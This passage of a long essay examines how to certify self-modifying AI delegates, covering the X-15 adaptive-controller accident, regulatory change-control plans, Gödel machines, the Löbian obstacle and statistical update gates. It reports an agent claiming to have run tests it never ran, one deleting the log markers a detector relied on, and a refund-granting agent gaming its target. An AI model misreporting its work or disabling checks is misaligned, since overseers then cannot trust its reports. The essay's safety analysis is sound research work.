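The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which predated the stability proofs. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the controller raised its gains until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered them, to keep them as high as possible. Pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the fixed controllers in the other two aircraft.

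On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up in flight and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence of events. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control repeatedly told him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. After another 17 seconds the aircraft started to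 break up.

NASA (2015) states that the electrical fault started the accident and the controller contributed to it. Barshi and colleagues name two main causes: nobody had tested the experiment's equipment for high altitude, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot, Adams, to the problem. They think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission. But they attribute the destruction of the aircraft during the dive to oscillations that the controller induced. The controller had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and Adams had forgotten to switch it off when he took manual control.

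Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. They represented the fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the new controller recovered. They conclude that with modern controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The new design explicitly accounts for a loss of effectiveness, so the test favoured it. The simulation also replaced the pilot with a simple control loop, so it couldn't reproduce his confusion over failing instruments.

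NASA gave adaptation a smaller role in the design for its Space Launch System rocket. A conventional controller with fixed gains provides most of the control. A simple adaptive part increases the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its course and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the software by flying more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories with an F/A-18 jet.

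### Permission for future changes

Regulators have a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning, because an approval covers the version they examined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*). Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024).

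Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. The company's plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as each version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The company would have to submit a new application to make the software detect tumours as well.

The FDA issued its draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024, as King & Spalding report in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software* (2024). The agency's website lists a final version dated August 2025, whose title begins *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

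Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which need a conformity assessment before they go on the market and another after any substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act dates from 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A delegate that only pays an office's invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

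Both rules resemble projection, since they permit learning within a range fixed beforehand. But projection comes with a proof that every gain in the range is safe, whereas the regulators rely on tests of each new version, and the EU lets providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. Both rules also require somebody to describe the changes in advance. An office could allow its delegate to learn new invoice layouts but not to add payees, though it could hardly list every note the delegate might write about a supplier.

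### What an AI delegate would need

The engineers could prove that the reactor would reach its target because they knew the form of the model, could measure the deviation and used a fixed learning rule. An AI delegate with open-ended tasks only partly meets these conditions.

The reactor model had only one unknown number, yet two small lags were enough to invalidate the proof. A payments delegate deals with suppliers, clerks and fraudsters, and nobody has an equation for how a fraudster reacts when the delegate learns to reject his invoices. The delegate's accounts, however, do follow an exact equation. Each payment raises the day's total by its own amount, so a guard can enforce a daily limit with certainty.

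A more serious difficulty is that the proof covers only what is measured. If the reactor's thermometer reads five degrees too low, the same proof guarantees that the reading reaches the target, while the reactor stays five degrees too hot. An office can measure how many invoices are open, how often clerks correct a payment or how suppliers rate the service. It can't measure whether the delegate has paid what the office owes, at least not at the moment of payment. A convergence proof about ratings would not have protected against the customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds, because the refunds helped to meet the target.

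Adaptive control could still be useful for small parts of the job. Suppose the delegate gives every invoice a suspicion score and sends those above a threshold to a clerk. A simple rule could adjust the threshold, within a permitted range that prevents drift, so that the clerk receives about twenty invoices a day. Because the number sent is easy to measure and raising the threshold never increases it, engineers could probably prove that the workload stays near twenty when the flow of invoices is reasonably steady. They would still need other evidence that the clerk receives the invoices that most need checking.

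The engineers chose k′ = g·x² because it makes the unwanted terms in V′ cancel. Gradient training also follows a fixed learning rule, but nobody knows a function comparable to V for the behaviour of a language model. The training loss can't take V's place, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch of examples may raise it on another. A delegate that learns by writing notes has no separate rule to analyse, because the model itself determines which lessons are recorded. If the delegate can also rewrite its learning procedure, the rule corresponding to k′ = g·x² may change while the system is running, and a proof that relied on the old rule would no longer apply.

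## Can a delegate that rewrites itself prove that each rewrite keeps its goal?

In theory, a delegate can prove this if its builders have written the goal into its code as a formula. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its learning procedure, but only after it has proved that the rewrite serves the goal. This is probably the closest thing to a goal guarantee by construction that anyone has worked out in detail.

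### The theorem that has to come first

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One does the job, by any method the builders choose. The other, a proof searcher, looks for improvements to the machine's code. It works from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. These describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code, the resources each computation uses and whatever the builders know about the environment. Another axiom defines the utility function u, which assigns a number to each state of the machine and its environment. Typically, u is the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

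The searcher generates candidates, pieces of code that would rewrite the machine, and tries to prove a target theorem about each of them:

u(the machine runs the candidate at time t) > u(the machine keeps its present code at time t).

Once it has such a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the payments delegate is a Gödel machine, and it finds the order for each invoice by reading through a list of 10,000 orders from the top. One candidate rewrite would sort the list once and then find each order by repeatedly halving the list, which takes at most 14 comparisons. Both methods find the same order, so there is a short proof that the payments stay the same and the computing costs fall. Another candidate would consult a clerk whenever an invoice comes from a supplier who has had no order for six months. That might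 save the office a lot of money, but only if enough of these invoices are fraudulent. The machine can't prove that this rewrite is an improvement, and so can't adopt it, unless its axioms include assumptions about suppliers that let it estimate the share of fraudulent invoices from past ones.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine misses every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time. He thinks this shouldn't worry anybody, since people can't do much without a proof either. But the office could try the six-month rule for a while without a proof and keep it if it caught enough fraud.

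The search would also take far too long. The searcher tests short programs that produce proofs, and the share of time it gives each program shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets a share of about 10^−30, so finding it takes about 10^30 times as long as running it. Schmidhuber proves that his search is optimal, but his definition of optimal ignores constant factors, including this one. He expects the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof for that change at the old speed.

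### Why one proof is meant to cover all later rewrites

Schmidhuber's target theorem takes later rewrites into account as well as the next one, because u covers the machine's whole remaining life. The left side of the theorem therefore covers everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites. If the first rewrite led to a ruinous second one, the first one's utility would be low and the theorem would be false. The right side includes every better candidate that the present searcher might still find, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting.

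The machine may even replace u, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old u. A delegate whose goal is to settle debts could therefore adopt a different goal only if it proved that the change would settle more debts. If repeating one action forever yields the highest reward, the machine may also delete its proof searcher and continue as a fixed program.

This guarantee holds only if the axioms are true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that they are consistent, and consistent axioms can still describe the hardware wrongly. The guarantee also covers only the goal that u expresses. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of the machine's memory both equal 1. Only outside input can change these bits. If a clerk sets them to 1 for every payment that looks correct, the machine's goal is to get the bits set, so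 a rewrite that made wrong payments look correct could come with a valid proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber explains what a proof of the target theorem would establish, but he doesn't show that the machine can find one when a rewrite changes the proof searcher. *Clarification of AI reflection problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a simple case. A machine considers a successor identical to it except for a faster proof checker, which lets it examine more candidates in the same time. The successor is clearly an improvement, but the present machine doesn't know which rewrites the successor will choose, only that it will have a proof for each of them.

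The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied this problem for years. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on "Vingean reflection", which means reasoning reliably about more intelligent future versions of oneself. *Tiling agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The Löbian obstacle prevents such an agent from proving that it may trust its successors.

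Suppose the payments delegate and its planned successor both reason in a proof system S, and each may make a payment only after proving in S that the payment is safe.

1. The delegate reads the successor's code and proves that the successor makes a payment only if S proves the payment safe.
2. It needs to conclude that these payments are in fact safe.
3. For this it needs the principle "if S proves A, then A". It can't foresee the payments, so it needs the principle for every statement A that the successor might prove.
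4. By Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, S can prove "if S proves A, then A" only when it can already prove A. If S proves the principle for every A, it proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

The theorem applies to any proof system that can express ordinary arithmetic. Its proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let A be any statement, true or false, and let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then A". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a derivation in twelve lines, which amounts to the following:

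1. Suppose S proves L. Then S proves "if S proves L, then A", because that is what L states.
2. S can also check its own proofs. If it proves L, it therefore proves "S proves L".
3. Putting the two together, S proves A. This reasoning can itself be carried out in S, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
4. The principle adds "if S proves A, then A". Hence S proves "if S proves L, then A".
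5. But this is L, so S has proved L.
6. By step 2, S then proves "S proves L", and with step 4 it proves A.

Nothing in these steps depends on what A is, so a delegate that accepted the principle could "prove" any payment safe.

The obstacle prevents a Gödel machine from proving the target theorem for many rewrites that any sensible person would approve. It doesn't make the machine dangerous, because if the machine's axioms are true, every target theorem it proves is also true.

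*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows how restrictive this is. A machine builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, S, and whose only task is to prove theorems. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can't conclude that A is true, even though it knows that the assistant reasons correctly within S. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

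Simply letting an agent trust its successors leads to a different failure, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the office asks its delegate to pay a certain invoice eventually, and a new version of the delegate takes over every morning. Today's version reasons that it doesn't need to pay the invoice today, because tomorrow's version has the same goal and will make sure it gets paid. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the invoice is never paid. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that naive forms of self-trust allow this paradox in one model based on formal logic. A deadline would help the office, since the last version before the deadline has no successor to rely on.

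### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way to get such a proof is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Suppose S0 is ordinary arithmetic, S1 is S0 with the added principle "if S0 proves A, then A", S2 adds the same principle for S1, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because no system includes the principle for its own proofs. A delegate that reasons in S100 can approve a successor that reasons in S99, but after 100 rewrites the last version can't approve another. Starting at a higher level postpones this limit, and a delegate that started at level one million could rewrite itself every day for more than 2,700 years. The greater drawback is that no successor may use a stronger system than its predecessor, however much mathematics people have discovered in the meantime.

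Weaver reports that *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) gives two ways to avoid the decline. In both, each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and no agent's proof system falls below a fixed strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but "nonstandard", and thinks some nonstandard element is probably unavoidable.

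Weaver's own proposal shows what "nonstandard" means here. He adds the term "assertible" to the proof system, for statements that have a perfect justification. The extended system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. But it has no rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", so the proof of Löb's theorem fails. Instead, the builders let the agent act on "A is assertible" as it would act on A. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

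This solves the problem of the assistant, but the agent can no longer assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. If it did, the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve. If it acts only after proving that its goal is assertible, the first agent can prove only that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. Each agent must therefore accept one more layer of "assertible" than its successor does. If the first agent accepts 1,000 layers, the chain ends after 1,000 successors, as it did with the weaker proof systems.

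Weaver avoids this with an endless list of symbols for numbers, k1, k2, k3 and so on, and the axioms k1 = k2 + 1, k2 = k3 + 1, and so on. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, because counting down from any whole number eventually reaches zero. But every proof uses only finitely many axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list if k1 is large enough. The axioms therefore never lead to a contradiction. The first agent's proof puts "it is assertible that" in front of the statement about its goal some unspecified, very large number of times, which is probably less definite than an office would want.

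Ahrenbach instead blocks the derivation at step 2. In his logics, an agent that believes something doesn't always believe that it believes it. Löb's theorem then no longer follows, and the agent can consistently hold that what it knows is true. This may suit human belief, which he wants to model, but it doesn't help a Gödel machine. Any proof system strong enough for arithmetic can check its own proofs, so the machine's builders can't leave step 2 out.

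Probability may offer a better way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. Unsigned working notes titled *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examine one of the paper's assumptions, that the agent correctly foresees its future choices. According to the notes, any error in this foresight carries over in full to the result. If the delegate's error is worth up to €50, a rewrite may look up to €50 better than staying unchanged. The assumption is demanding because the purpose of a more capable successor is to make choices that the delegate can't work out itself.

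### Checking every proof when it arrives

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent has to approve proofs it hasn't seen. If a fixed checker examines each proof before the change takes effect, nobody needs the general principle. Weaver mentions two such arrangements, one in which a successor may prove theorems but not act, and one in which certain parts of the machine's code can't be rewritten.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a small working interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The programs it runs can change the rules by which it runs them, but each change must come with a proof that programs which worked before still give the same results. A person, a language model or a search program can write the proof, and Lean, a program that checks logical steps, verifies it.

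Normally a number can't be used as a command in this language. One accepted change makes a number used this way multiply whatever follows it, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof for it exists.

This is the composition argument of Melo and colleagues, except that the running system now helps build its next version. But each change preserves only a property of the system's outputs. A payments delegate could give the same answers as before on all old invoices and still treat a new kind of invoice in a way the office would hate.

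Amin's system also allows changes to its criteria for accepting proofs, as long as a checker one level up approves each change. This again raises the question of whether to trust future proofs. She lists the theory of such repeated self-reference as an open question.

### Rice's theorem applied to rewrites

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no method can certify in general that a system will still be safe after its next rewrite. He represents self-modification as a program Φ that takes the present system's code and returns the next system's code. He then asks for which systems Φ leaves the verdict, safe or unsafe, unchanged.

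If Φ's effect depends only on what the present system computes, then "Φ leaves the verdict unchanged" is a semantic property. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it has this property, provided that some systems have it and some don't. To meet this condition, Gumbau Mezquita assumes that Φ turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one.

The theorem therefore covers only rules that already break the property in some case. A rule such as "install the change if Lean accepts its proof, and otherwise leave the code alone" never makes a safe system unsafe, as long as the proofs concern the right property and Lean is sound. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply to a rule that permits only a small, fixed set of changes, although such a rule gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

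He also concludes more than his theorem supports. He claims that, under its assumptions, no algorithm can take a system *known to be safe* and decide whether the next version will be safe. One of his examples contradicts this. In it, "safe" means that the system returns an answer for every input, and Φ removes every answer except the one for input 0. No rewritten system is safe, so for any system known to be safe the correct prediction is "no". The problem is undecidable here only because it may be unknown whether the present system is safe, and an office would have checked that before the first rewrite.

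A similar conclusion does hold for some rewriting rules. Suppose each delegate stores a script that it never runs, and the rewrite activates the script. The present delegate is safe whatever the script contains, but the next one's safety depends on the script. Because the script can be any program, a checker that always correctly predicted whether the next delegate would be safe could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The office therefore has good reason to forbid unrestricted rewriting and to install a change only when it comes with a proof of safety.

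Gumbau Mezquita also claims that a certificate can last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. The payment model with the €1,000 clip is a counterexample to the first claim, because its proposals can change after every lesson but no payment ever exceeds €1,000.

The second part depends on his definition of "general", which includes unrestricted self-modification, so a system with any restriction on rewriting counts as narrow under it. People usually call an AI system general because it can do many kinds of task, and a delegate that needs a proof before it replaces its own code can still write programs, answer letters and plan a budget.

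It does lose the useful changes that come without a proof. How much this matters depends on the kind of change. Proofs are often available for faster ways to compute the same thing, but hardly ever for a better sense of which invoices look suspicious. For a delegate meant to improve mainly in judgement, Gumbau Mezquita exaggerates a real problem.

### A network has no line of code for its goal

Schmidhuber's machine needs a complete description of its own code. We could write one for a language model, since its weights are known numbers, but we would still lack the axiom for u, because nobody can point to the weights that contain a trained network's goal or write down the formula they represent. The builders of a Gödel machine know where the utility function is stored and can prove that a rewrite serves it.

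The office could put the goal, such as "pay what the office owes", in a text file and give the file to the model with every invoice. A checker could then easily confirm that no rewrite had altered the file. But how the model acts on the text depends on its weights, and with new weights it might act differently on the same instruction.

The office could also write a formula for u outside the network and require a proof that each new set of weights increases u. That proof would have to cover how the network behaves on every invoice it might receive and how clerks and suppliers react. No verifier can yet prove even how a language model would behave on every such invoice.

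### Scores in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up the requirement of proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system improves a programming agent, a language model with fixed weights surrounded by ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. It works as follows:

1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one.
2. It picks an agent from the archive and lets it read the records of tasks it failed.
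3. The agent proposes a change to its own code and carries it out, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. If it still works and can edit code, it enters the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step that compares several attempted repairs. Choosing the best of many agents by score tends to overstate how good that agent is, but the improvements also carried over to other language models.

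Agents in the archive may also have low scores, because a change that makes an agent worse can later lead to a better agent. The original Gödel machine would accept such a change only if it could first prove the later benefit.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also report that some agents claimed to have run software tests that they had never run. The researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using markers that the agent's code wrote into its log whenever it used a tool. One agent cheated by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and received a perfect score because the detector no longer worked.

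If the utility function had been the score, requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because removing the markers did raise the score and a Gödel machine could have proved that it would. The researchers needed to put the markers where the agent couldn't change them, just as the office has to keep the bank password out of the delegate's reach. A later design, the Statistical Gödel Machine, still tests each change but requires statistical evidence that the change is an improvement.

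### Models that help to build their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine left the weights of its language model unchanged, but AI companies now use their models to help produce the next model, which has new weights. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the ability of recent models to "accelerate their own development".

These models are not Gödel machines, and people still decide which successor to train and release. But the successor's goal comes from its training, and the present model may write the training code or select the examples. For the two-weight payment model, one mismatched invoice was enough to determine which rule the model learned. A model preparing this data could leave out that invoice, by accident or on purpose, and an engineer reviewing thousands of correct examples could easily overlook the omission.

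## Can statistical tests on each change replace the proof?

When nobody can prove that a change is safe, an update gate can test the new version on examples and install it only if the results are good enough. The office chooses how much risk of error to accept. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, but the method also works for language models because it doesn't require looking inside them.

Philip Thomas and colleagues developed this idea in 2019 under the name Seldonian algorithms. The user specifies what must not happen and the required confidence level. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate solution and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and changes nothing.

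Suppose the office wants 95% confidence that a new version of its delegate gets fewer than 2% of payments wrong. It has kept 149 checked invoices out of training. A version with an error rate of 2% or more would get all of them right with a probability of at most 0.98^149, or 4.9%. The office therefore installs the new version only if it gets all 149 right.

One such test is not enough for a delegate that keeps proposing changes. If it proposes 20 bad versions and each has a 5% chance of passing on fresh invoices, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

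### An error budget for all future changes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of ever making such a mistake. Their gate compares each candidate with the version now running, and a mistake means accepting a candidate that is no better. Every test uses up part of a fixed error budget, for example 0.05. One rule they give allows the nth test an error probability of

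0.05 / (n(n + 1)).

Since 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), most terms cancel in the sum, and the error chances for the first n tests add up to 0.05 · (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always below 0.05. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the chances for the individual tests, so the office can run the gate forever and still be 95% sure of never accepting a change that is no improvement. Failed attempts also count as tests, because otherwise the delegate could keep trying until it got lucky.

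The first test may err with a probability of at most 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the hundredth only about 0.000005. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 15 invoices, and the new one is right on 12 of them. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is about 0.018. This result is enough to accept the first change but not the second. If the new version is right in every disagreement, six disagreements are enough for the first change, but the hundredth needs 18.

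Wu and colleagues ran the gate on a small image classifier. The first candidate's accuracy on the test images was 11.9 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, and the gate installed it. The next candidate gained 0.43 points on the images used to select it but did slightly worse than the installed version on a fresh sample, so the gate rejected it. These two attempts show that the procedure runs, but they provide little evidence about its error rate over hundreds of changes.

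### What the certificate covers

The guarantee covers only the average of one declared score on examples drawn in a declared way. If the office scores its delegate by the share of correct payments, a version that gets two more invoices in a hundred right can pass even if it sends €50,000 to a fraudster once a year. Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses and can't make up for a badly chosen score. The guarantee also doesn't compare the delegate's whole future with and without the change, as the proof-based Gödel machine was meant to. It holds only if the delegate can't alter the test, its data or the record of the budget.

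A strict gate also rejects good changes. In one simplified model, Wu and colleagues calculated that their test would have a 29% chance of accepting a modest improvement at an error level of 0.05, but only a 5% chance at the lower level left for the tenth attempt. No test limited to 512 observations could exceed 15% at that lower level.

More observations would help, and a formula in the paper gives a number sufficient for a simple test. To detect a gain of five percentage points with 90% probability, about 9,500 invoices are enough for the first change, about 20,000 for the hundredth and about 40,000 for the millionth. The shrinking error levels are therefore less of a problem than they look. But at 500 invoices a month, the office would need 19 months to test even the first change.

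In simulations, 3% to 4% of runs had at least one mistake when each change got a separate 5% test, compared with about 0.2% under the lifetime budget. But nearly all the mistakes the budget prevented were changes that had no effect, and the runs that used it ended with lower performance because the gate refused more good changes. For many offices, separate tests would probably be the better choice.

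Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a compromise that limits the expected share of bad changes among the accepted ones. Each accepted change makes later tests less strict than they would otherwise be. In their experiments, the average share of inferior updates was 2.78%, compared with 45.59% for a gate that accepted any change that scored higher. If the office set the limit at 5% and accepted 40 changes, it should be prepared for about two bad ones. That is tolerable if a bad change costs a few late fees, but not if it can empty the account.

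### Eighty-seven good changes in a million

Scrivens (2026) argues in the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that gates which judge changes by a score can achieve much less than proofs can. The preprint studies "classifier gates", which compute some features of a proposed change and use them to accept or reject it.

In the main example, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmful changes and on 1 for good ones. The separation is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 1. The gate is allowed one error on average over a million changes.

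1. Each harmful change may pass with a probability of one in a million. Dividing the budget equally is best, because each further increase in the permitted error admits fewer additional good changes.
2. A value from a bell curve lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above its average with that probability, so the gate has to set its threshold at 4.75.
3. A good change passes if it scores 3.75 above its own average, which happens with a probability of 0.0000872.
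4. Over a million changes this gives 87.

If all million changes are good, the gate accepts 87 of them. If all are harmful, it accepts one on average. If half are good, it accepts about 44 good changes and an average of 0.5 harmful ones.

The ceiling rises slowly, from 33 at 10,000 changes to 87 at a million. Scrivens proves that the expected number of accepted good changes stays finite, even over an endless run, if the permitted error falls in proportion to 1/n² or any similar power. With the rule 0.05/(n(n + 1)) and a separation of 1, I get an expected total of about 0.6, so the office could easily never accept a good change.

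Scrivens contrasts the 87 with 500,000 for a sound verifier, one that never accepts a harmful change. Scrivens gets this figure by assuming that the verifier passes half of all good changes. In Scrivens's own tests the rates were 35% and 29%, which would give 352,000 and 286,000, still thousands of times more than 87.

But the classifier's figure depends heavily on the separation. Suppose the scores overlap only because the measurement is noisy, and the office averages 25 independent measurements of each change. The noise then falls to a fifth, which raises the separation to 5, and the same error budget allows about 600,000 good changes, more than the figure assumed for the verifier. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for gates with bounded evidence per change, and also note that collecting more evidence can avoid it.

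If some harmful changes have the same features as good ones, averaging doesn't help and the ceiling is a serious limit. Scrivens lists several exceptions, including changes whose scores don't overlap, changes from a finite set, and systems that restrict changes in advance to a safe region. Scrivens also grants that a classifier may be good enough for a hundred changes or fewer. The theorem about endless runs fails if the permitted error falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n·(ln n)²), but the ceiling for any fixed number of changes remains.

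### A ball around a proved point

Scrivens's verifier starts from one setting of the weights, θ0, that somebody has already proved safe with a margin m. It also needs a Lipschitz limit L, like the one for image classifiers, on how much the relevant behaviour can change when the weights move. Every setting closer to θ0 than

r = m / L

is then safe. These settings form a ball around θ0, and the gate only has to check whether the new weights lie inside it.

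This check is also a yes-or-no rule based on features of the change. The ceiling doesn't apply to it because it uses the exact weights, and the ball contains no harmful settings that could overlap with the good ones. So the difference is in what information the gate has and what somebody has proved beforehand.

The delegate also can't become better than the best version inside the ball, however many changes it makes there. Going further requires a new proof around a new point. The 500,000 figure counts accepted changes, so it doesn't measure progress. With limits that Scrivens derived mathematically, the ball has room for only about 3.5 training steps on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 2.3 on a model with seven billion weights.

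For a test on GPT-2, Scrivens therefore estimated L by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five as a safety margin. The test changed only 147,456 added weights, not the model's original 124 million. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball passed. This rules out a failure rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't prove that every change inside the ball is safe.

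Of 100 changes outside the ball, 92 were also safe and eight failed. The margin was 16.31 and the estimate of L was 0.168, so no change within a distance of 97 should have failed. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53 and reports only that the failures lay at more than 1.5 times that distance. If any lay within 97, the estimate of L was too low. In any case, a delegate that predicts text well but pays fraudsters would pass this test.

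### Keeping the family of models small enough

A test on past invoices is useful only if good results carry over to new ones. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how self-modification can prevent this. Suppose the delegate flags every invoice above some threshold as suspicious. A moderate number of past cases is enough to choose a good threshold. But if the delegate can also add an exception for any individual invoice, it can fit every past case perfectly without learning anything that helps it judge new ones.

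The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For rules with a single limit it is 1, because any limit that flags an invoice for €100 also flags one for €500. For rules with unlimited exceptions it is infinite.

Wang and colleagues prove that the family of all models a system could reach by changing itself is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that some fixed number of examples is enough to find nearly the best model in the family with high probability, whatever the distribution of the data. A system that judges its changes by how well they fit past data can easily leave a family with finite VC dimension, because enlarging a family never worsens its best fit to that data. The system may still learn well on the data it encounters, but it no longer has a guarantee that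 covers every distribution.

Their remedy is a rule with two gates:

1. The error rate on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that the theory allows for, and τ is the improvement the office wants.
2. The new model must belong to a family whose VC dimension is at most K. The builders have to fix this family before anyone looks at the validation set.

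For example, let ε be 1.5 percentage points and τ be 1 point, so the measured error has to fall by at least 4 points. If it falls from 10% to 6%, the old version's true error is at least 8.5% and the new one's is at most 7.5%, so the true improvement is at least 1 point. If the true error starts at 10% and no model in the family can get below 2%, the gate will accept at most eight changes.

The office can reuse the same validation set without using up an error budget, because the value of ε holds for every model in the family at once. The number of validation examples needed depends on K. If we ignore constant factors, an ε of 1.5 points requires about 58,000 examples when K is 10 but more than four billion when K is a million. Large networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the rule is practical only for small parts of a delegate, such as the one that scores invoices for suspicion.

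The guarantee also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution and that the delegate can't change the gates. Wang and colleagues point out that if the delegate can change the gates, the gates themselves need protection, a problem they don't claim to have solved.

### The delegate makes its own evidence

Unlike the subject of an ordinary statistical test, a delegate that acts in an office chooses the data it is tested on. Suppose the present version handles 90 easy invoices with an error rate of 1% and 10 hard ones with an error rate of 40%, so it gets 95.1% right overall. A new version passes all hard invoices to a clerk and makes mistakes on 2% of the easy ones. Its score rises to 98%, although its error rate on the easy invoices has doubled. The office can prevent this misleading comparison by giving both versions the same invoices, but it can't do the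 same with customers or suppliers who react to what the delegate did last month.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) treats this as the basic problem of self-improving agents. Most guarantees for learning systems assume that the data, the evaluator and the set of possible models don't depend on the learner. If an agent produces these itself, those guarantees no longer apply. Sengupta adds that this doesn't prove the agent will fail. Learning can still converge if each change shifts the data only a little.

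His own system keeps the language model fixed and permits changes only to the code around it and to a small component that chooses among written instructions. The gates use anytime-valid tests, which, unlike ordinary tests, keep their guarantee even if somebody checks the results after every example and stops once they are good enough. But he states that he doesn't prove the guarantees survive when the agent makes its own data.

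The experiments don't settle the question either. On 52 programming tasks, the complete system solved four more tasks with one language model and five more with another, in a single run each. Sengupta did these runs without the component that applies the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate to changes in the agent's code, because it took too long.

### Tests that the agent wrote itself

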